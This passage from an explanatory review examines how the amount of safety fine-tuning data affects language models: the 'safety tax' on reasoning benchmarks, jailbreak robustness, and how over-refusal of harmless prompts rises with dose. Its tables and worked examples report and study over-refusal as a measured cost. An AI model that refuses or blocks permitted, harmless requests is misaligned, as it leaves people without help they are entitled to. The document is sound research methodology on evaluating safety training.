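The experiment compares one amount of each kind of text with none, so it can't show whether a larger amount would have worked better. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too little. Without safety training, the effect of the documents is easier to isolate, but the results are not evidence about the dose of safety fine-tuning in a released model.

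For released models, outside readers mostly depend on system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" and reports that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That statement omits the amount of safety data, the mix ratio and the stopping rule, so readers can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the techniques and how much from a larger dose. The distinction matters because more data alone can make a model much safer, as Guan and colleagues found.

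The public summary of Astra's training content under the EU AI Act reports quantities, but in very wide bands. For text, OpenAI ticked the top band, which is more than 10 trillion tokens. The band below it runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion. If Astra's safety data consisted of 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each (invented figures), it would make up at most 0.0005% of the text, and doubling or removing it would not change the reported band.

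Safeguards outside training can also affect a model's scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. A difference in refusals between the two is therefore not evidence that one had more safety fine-tuning.

External safeguards can have a large effect on safety results. Meta reported that when it used Llama Guard 3 to filter both the prompts and the responses of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, violations in English fell by 86% and false refusals rose by 102%, with no change to the model's weights. Readers therefore can't estimate the effect of training from a published score that doesn't separate the model from its filters.

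Even a clean score for the model alone doesn't show whether the developer chose a good dose. Suppose a developer reports 2% unsafe responses and 10% over-refusal. If half the safety data would have given 3% and 4%, the second half reduced unsafe responses very little and raised over-refusal a lot. If half would have given 12% and 9%, the extra data was well worth using. Someone choosing between finished products can manage with the final scores, but a developer who wants to learn from the recipe needs the dose and preferably results at a second dose.

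### Developers' evidence compared with academic studies

Meta used more than three times as many helpfulness examples as the largest academic mix described above, and its safety examples followed detailed guidelines. OpenAI tested reinforcement learning, which most academic studies of dose leave out. Over-refusal still rose with the dose in both developers' experiments, so it isn't only a side effect of small models and inexpensive data.

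The academic studies are easier to check. *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, reports results on public tests for Llama-3.1-8B trained on each of four amounts of safety data. The table shows how often the model complied when the safety examples contained only a statement of refusal. AdvBench is a set of harmful prompts.

| Safety examples | AdvBench prompts answered | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
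|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% |

*Refuse without Refusal* shows that 256 safety examples were enough for AdvBench and that adding more mostly increased over-refusal. Meta used about fifty times as many safety examples, and its highest false-refusal rate on borderline prompts was 27%. The two tests contain different prompts, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason not to copy the number of examples from one recipe to another. The content of Meta's responses and its large stock of helpfulness data may both have limited over-refusal.

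Neither developer provides much evidence about chance variation. Meta describes one model for each of its six doses. Mu and colleagues average five checkpoints from late in training. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't measure how much a second run would differ.

The developers also chose their own measures, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce its Llama 3 safety results because the benchmarks are internal. Internal tests don't always produce better-looking results. OpenAI's model trained on human safety labels over-refused 15.6% of the prompts in the company's internal test, but only 4.5% of the prompts the company used from XSTest, a public benchmark.

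The measured rate of unsafe responses can depend as much on the judge as on the prompts. Mu and colleagues tested three models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat and scored the responses with three automatic judges. For the model trained without safety data, the unsafe-response rate was 31% with OpenAI's rule-based judge, 26% with its moderation model and 14% with Meta's Llama Guard 2. The order of the models was the same under all three judges: the model trained on human safety labels was safest, and the one without safety data was least safe. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any of the rates, at least when the models differ this much.

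## Comparisons made at a single dose and how they mislead

A developer's published scores describe a model at one dose, and most papers that compare safety training methods test each method at only one dose. Such a comparison can be accurate and still lead readers to choose the wrong method, because the methods may rank differently at another dose. Recent work on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, includes several examples.

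### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety training makes reasoning models worse at reasoning. Its main model, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary Qwen model further trained on worked reasoning examples. That training had raised its average accuracy on three benchmarks from 40.8% to 63.4%, but also its share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned all the model's weights on 1,000 examples from one of two safety datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short thought ("I should not answer this question!") followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, each example has its own long chain of thought. The benchmarks in the table cover competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and other mathematics problems (MATH500).

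| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved reasoning accuracy. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered reasoning accuracy by about 7 points. The 10-point drop on AIME24 after SafeChain amounts to only three questions, because the benchmark has 30, but accuracy also fell on the other two benchmarks.

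Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples and five epochs in every run, and they didn't measure over-refusal. They conclude that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results show this trade-off for two recipes at this one dose. Calling it unavoidable is a much stronger claim, because it means that no smaller dose and no other recipe could make the model safer without making it worse at reasoning.

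It is also unclear how much of the loss is in reasoning ability. DirectRefusal teaches the model to think for one sentence and then refuse, and a model that does this with a mathematics problem scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it. After this training, s1.1-32B scored 8 points lower than the ordinary Qwen model it came from, which would be surprising if it had lost only some of the skill it had gained since. A smaller dose, or some ordinary problems in the training data, might have prevented much of the damage.

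### Two attempts to avoid the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They have the model restate each thought and answer from a safety dataset in its own words. They filter out restatements that ramble or comment on the task, use the original text instead, and then train the model on the result.

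They compared original and refined data on s1.1-7B, using the same learning rate and number of epochs. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, whose examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose examples begin with an assessment of whether the request is harmful. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks and the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful prompts.

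| Dataset | Accuracy: original, refined | Safe responses: original, refined |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5%, 48.7% | 99.5%, 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7%, 44.1% | 98.4%, 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1%, 42.3% | 98.4%, 98.4% |

At the same nominal dose, the model responded unsafely to 8.8% of WildJailbreak prompts after training on the refined version of DirectRefusal, compared with 1.2% after training on the original. The refined data may simply be a weaker dose, in which case a smaller amount of the original data might do nearly as well.

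Another of their experiments gives some support for this. Accuracy, apparently on MATH500, was 56.6% after training on 100 original DirectRefusal examples and 16.4% after training on 600. MATH500 accuracy was 10.2% after training on all 1,000, compared with 65.6% after training on 1,000 refined examples. Accuracy with the refined data was therefore 55 points higher than with 1,000 original examples, but only about 9 points higher than with 100. Xie and colleagues don't report safety at 100 examples, but training on just 10 raised the share of safe responses to 89.3%.

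R1-ACT gives better evidence for the method. Original and refined data led to the same scores on all three safety tests and almost the same rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails (40.0% and 39.9%), but accuracy was 21 points higher with the refined data. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on refined DirectRefusal examples with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights. The model's rate of safe responses rose to 98.7%, and its accuracy was 59.2%, slightly higher than before safety training. If the result holds in other runs, this one model refutes the claim that the tax is unavoidable. The model may still over-refuse, since the study seems to report over-refusal only for the original data.

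Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to eliminate the tax with reinforcement learning. They define it as

$$T(\theta)=\max\big(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big),$$

where $J$ is performance on reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ the original model and $\theta$ the trained one. By this definition, the tax belongs to a particular checkpoint and can change with every further step.

Their method rewards the model for recognizing harmful intent, keeping both thought and answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering useful advice. It also trains on reasoning problems. The safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$ when a step along $g_s$ would make reasoning worse. With $u$ as the unit vector in the direction of $g_r$, this happens when $g_s\cdot u<0$, and the method then uses

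$$g_s-(g_s\cdot u)\,u$$

in place of $g_s$, which keeps only the part of the safety gradient at right angles to $g_r$.

For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average accuracy on five general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%. The accompanying proof shows that a small enough step does no harm to reasoning. For steps of realistic size, it only limits the total loss of reasoning ability to a sum with one term per step, so the limit gets looser as training goes on. The experiments on this model ran for at most 160 steps, and a longer run might reduce accuracy more.

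Sun and colleagues don't say whether they matched data or training steps between their method and the ones they compare it with. Their test without the gradient correction suggests that the correction contributed little. Without it, MATH500 accuracy was 90.6% instead of 93.1%, and the model solved two fewer of the 166 programming problems in LiveCodeBench.

The main drawback was over-refusal. The model with the best safety scores refused 47.7% of harmless prompts on average across three tests, compared with 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, and the average of two safety scores fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning benchmarks would see almost no drawback to the version trained without those prompts.

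### An example of two methods at two doses

Suppose a researcher tests two invented methods, A and B, with 500 and 2,000 safety examples.

| Method and dose | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A, 500 examples | 12% | 3% |
| B, 500 examples | 8% | 9% |
| A, 2,000 examples | 4% | 6% |
| B, 2,000 examples | 3% | 25% |

A comparison using only 500 examples would show that B is safer but causes some over-refusal. A comparison using only 2,000 would also show that B is safer, by one point. But A with 2,000 examples is safer than B with 500 and over-refuses less, so a developer who can get 2,000 examples has no reason to use B with 500. When both use 2,000, B refuses four times as many harmless prompts as A for a one-point gain in safety.

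If only 500 examples exist, the comparison at 500 is the right one, and the choice of method depends on how much over-refusal the developer will accept. It is a mistake to treat the amount of data as a property of the method when the developer can change it.

Chance can also mislead. On the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, over-refusal rates of 6% and 9% differ by only seven or eight prompts, which could easily happen by chance. Detecting a three-point difference between these rates four times out of five would take about 1,200 prompts.

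### Rankings and curves that change direction

Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on 10 examples from each dataset and compared the results with those from the full sets (959 examples for R1-ACT and 1,000 for the others). Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 55.1% of BeaverTails prompts and refused none of XSTest's safe prompts.

| Dataset | Harmful answers: 10 examples, full set | Over-refusal: 10 examples, full set |
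|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 3.1%, 17.1% | 69.8%, 50.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 5.7%, 1.2% | 48.2%, 50.2% |
| R1-ACT | 28.8%, 40.0% | 56.2%, 18.8% |

STAR-1 led to the fewest harmful answers with 10 examples, but DirectRefusal did with the full sets. R1-ACT caused more over-refusal than DirectRefusal with 10 examples and far less with the full sets. Each figure seems to come from one run, and a different choice of 10 examples could change the 10-example results, but a gap like that between 17.1% and 1.2% on 1,000 prompts is too large to be explained by sampling error in the test.

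Some of the curves also rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Over-refusal with R1-ACT rose from 0% in the untrained model to 56.2% at 10 examples, then fell to 18.8% with the full dataset. A straight line between the two endpoints would predict about 0.2% at 10 examples. Xie and colleagues explain that their 10 examples all contained harmful requests, while the full dataset also has harmless ones for the model to answer. The mix ratio therefore changed along with the number of examples. They don't explain why harmful answers with STAR-1 fell to 3.1% and then rose to 17.1%.

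A model trained on a smaller dose of STAR-1 is at least as safe as one trained on the full dataset, and it over-refuses at least as much. Someone who tests only the full dataset could easily conclude that a smaller dose would reduce both safety and over-refusal.

### Scores near the floor or the ceiling

When a model already refuses almost every harmful prompt, the test cannot distinguish a moderate dose from an excessive one, as in the earlier worked example with $\beta$. A rise in refusal from 98.2% to 99.3% would be only three or four more refusals on a test the size of StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Two methods can therefore look tied on safety even when one causes twice as much over-refusal.

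*Refuse without Refusal* reports a comparison in which compliance rates were close to zero. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of plain harmful requests, training on 256 refusal statements looked slightly safer than training on 256 reasons for refusing. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the requests after training on the statements and 6% after training on the reasons. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 1% and 6%.

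The ranking reversed on harder tests, most of which used jailbreaks. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama complied with 25% of prompts after training on the statements and 20% after training on the reasons. For Mistral, the figures were 27% and 15%. The plain requests produced so few failures that a few prompts determined which method looked safer.

### Equal doses on paper with unequal effects

Huang and colleagues applied the same safety training to two more reasoning models built from the same Qwen model as s1.1-32B. The figures in each table cell are from before safety training, after DirectRefusal and after SafeChain, in that order.

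| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4%, 0.8%, 30.8% | 58.6%, 35.4%, 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% | 55.6%, 40.4%, 54.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% | 49.5%, 34.8%, 41.4% |

The same 1,000 SafeChain examples reduced harmful answers by 30 points in s1.1 and by 9 in the DeepSeek model, but not at all in LIMO, which still lost 8 points of accuracy. A study of LIMO alone would have found lower accuracy and no improvement in safety.

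The DeepSeek model lost only one point of accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses. Text that resembles a model's own output changes the model less, so the same number of examples acts as a smaller dose. This also fits the smaller gain in safety.

The same model can lose different amounts of accuracy under what looks like the same recipe. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, and its MATH500 accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, while Huang and colleagues saw it fall from 91.6% to 48.8%. The two groups scored answers differently, and their batch sizes may also have differed, but the starting scores were similar, so scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Knowing that a model was trained on a thousand examples for five epochs is therefore not enough to predict how much accuracy it will lose.

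In the QLoRA experiment by Xie and colleagues, the model trained on the original DirectRefusal data seems to have received almost no effective dose. Its scores on all three sets of harmful prompts were exactly the same as the untrained model's. With the same training settings, refined data raised the average from 38.3% to 98.7%. But the original data had worked very well with full fine-tuning, so this gap may overstate the advantage of refinement. A higher learning rate might have closed most of the gap.

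### Choosing the checkpoint on the test

A comparison is also unfair when the researcher uses the best checkpoint for one method and the last checkpoint for the other, much as in the SafeLoRA comparison. If 12 checkpoints each have a true unsafe-response rate of 10%, the lowest rate measured among them on a 300-prompt test would be about 7.2% on average, assuming independent errors. A new method could therefore seem almost 3 points safer than an equally safe old one.

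Choosing a checkpoint on one measure also changes the dose. In the political-refusal runs of López-Ávila and colleagues, later epochs could reduce over-refusal but increase unsafe responses, so selecting for the lowest unsafe-response rate would tend to favour checkpoints that refuse too much. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts would remove the bias in its score, but the choice would still favour over-refusal.

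### Two studies that checked more than one dose

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives at several doses. They fine-tuned models on harmless tasks, such as the GSM8K mathematics problems, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded afterwards, so the question was how well each objective protects existing safety. Besides ordinary supervised training, DPO and supervised training with a KL penalty, they tested three less familiar objectives:

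- Conditional fine-tuning adds a label to each prompt that marks the kind of response to give.
- Inoculation prompting openly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request.
- ORPO combines supervised training with a term that favours a preferred response over a rejected one.

Vennemeyer and colleagues stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. At 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, they found that jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under every objective. At 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, success rates differed widely between objectives. Models trained with supervised training or DPO became vulnerable fastest, and those trained with ORPO were the most robust.

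Someone who tested only the small budgets would have concluded that the objective doesn't matter for safety. They would also have thought ORPO a poor choice, because its task accuracy was lower there and its robustness about the same. At 800,000 tokens on GSM8K, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time after ORPO and 9.3% after inoculation prompting, but accuracy was 60.0% and 73.5% respectively. So even at the large budget, ORPO was only slightly more robust than inoculation prompting and much less accurate.

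The evidence for the divergence is weaker than this account suggests. Averaged over budgets and jailbreaks on GSM8K, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after supervised training and 11.5% with the KL penalty. If the objectives start out alike and supervised training becomes the most vulnerable, the supervised average should be the highest of the six, but it is the second lowest. On the other three tasks, the averages are too close to separate the objectives. All six also used the same learning rate, which may suit some better than others.

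*Refuse without Refusal* repeated its comparison with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. Training on reasons alone led to the least over-refusal in all four models at every dose. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model answered at the lowest and highest doses. The three figures are for statements alone, reasons alone and both together, in that order.

| Model | 256 safety examples | 2,048 safety examples |
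|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 71%, 39% | 16%, 70%, 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 56%, 75%, 49% | 41%, 68%, 43% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50%, 68%, 44% | 40%, 60%, 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31%, 65%, 37% | 20%, 54%, 34% |

The winner is the same throughout, which makes the main result much more convincing than a single dose could, but the other two change order. For Llama with 256 examples, adding a reason to the refusal statement seems to increase over-refusal, lowering the share of safe prompts answered from 48% to 39%. With 2,048 examples, adding a reason greatly reduces over-refusal, raising the share from 16% to 35%. Mistral and Gemma also switch order, but at the higher dose the margins are small enough to be chance.

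The results at 256 examples were enough to identify the best format. But they led to the opposite conclusion from the results at 2,048 examples about whether explanations help a model that already learns from refusal statements.

### When one dose is enough

A single-dose test is the right test for a claim about one released model. A company that wants to know whether its assistant refuses too many medical questions does not need to test a version trained with half the safety data. A claim about one released model also meets the consistency assumption, because it concerns one recorded version of the treatment.

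Testing a single dose can also be enough to show that something is possible. Huang and colleagues showed with one recipe that safety training can badly damage reasoning, and one counterexample can show that the damage is avoidable. A single dose is also enough to evaluate a published dataset that people will use whole with a fixed recipe, since the dose is then part of the product.

Limited compute is a better reason for testing only one dose in some kinds of training than in others. Sun and colleagues trained a 671-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on 1,024 processors, and few groups could repeat that at five doses. The training in *Safety Tax* needed much less compute. On eight H200 GPUs, training on 1,000 examples took about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain. If the time grows in proportion to the data, training on 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples from each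 dataset with three seeds would take about five hours.

Evaluation also takes time, especially with long chains of thought. In the DPO experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, it took far longer than training. A researcher can save time by testing every model on a few hundred prompts, then running the full set of benchmarks only on the doses that still look competitive. If even that is impractical, a single-dose comparison is still worth publishing, as long as the conclusion states the dose.

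### What a dose-aware comparison needs

The doses should span the range over which the outcomes change, with at least one before the unsafe-response rate levels off and one well after. For s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, that would mean starting below 10 examples, because 10 are enough to remove most harmful answers, and continuing to 1,000, because accuracy is still falling there. The curve should also show the untrained model, and the mix ratio and number of steps at each dose.

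Each method also needs its own tuning. Using one learning rate for every method favours whichever method that rate suits. It is fairer to try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using separate validation prompts.

Fixed settings carried over from earlier work can also make a comparison misleading. The FalseReject training recipe uses a 90:10 data ratio from earlier work and doesn't vary it. Another dataset might do better at a different ratio, so comparing datasets only at 90:10 can't show which is better when each is used at a ratio that suits it.

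Researchers should then compare unsafe-response rates at the same level of over-refusal, even if the methods need different numbers of examples to reach it. This isn't possible yet in the invented example, because A's over-refusal runs from 3% to 6% and B's from 9% to 25%, and these ranges don't overlap. Suppose another run of B, with 200 examples, gives 13% unsafe responses and 5% over-refusal. Interpolating between A's two doses gives about 6.7% unsafe responses at 5% over-refusal, so A is safer by about 6 points. For reasoning models, researchers should make a similar comparison for accuracy, since two models with equal over-refusal can still differ in how well they solve problems.

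It takes several seeds to tell a real difference from luck. Xie and colleagues report accuracies of 16.4% and 29.0% for what seems to be the same setting, 600 original DirectRefusal examples. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the difference between two methods with three seeds each has a standard error of 3.3 points. A true gap of 3 points would need about 14 seeds per method to reach two standard errors, so with three seeds it is better to report a tie.

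Finally, the researcher should fix the stopping rule before looking at any test results and apply it to every method. The rule could be to keep the last checkpoint, or the one with the lowest unsafe-response rate among those with at most 5% over-refusal on the validation prompts. If none of a method's checkpoints qualifies, the paper should report that as the method's result, because loosening the limit afterwards would allow that method a dose that the others weren't allowed.
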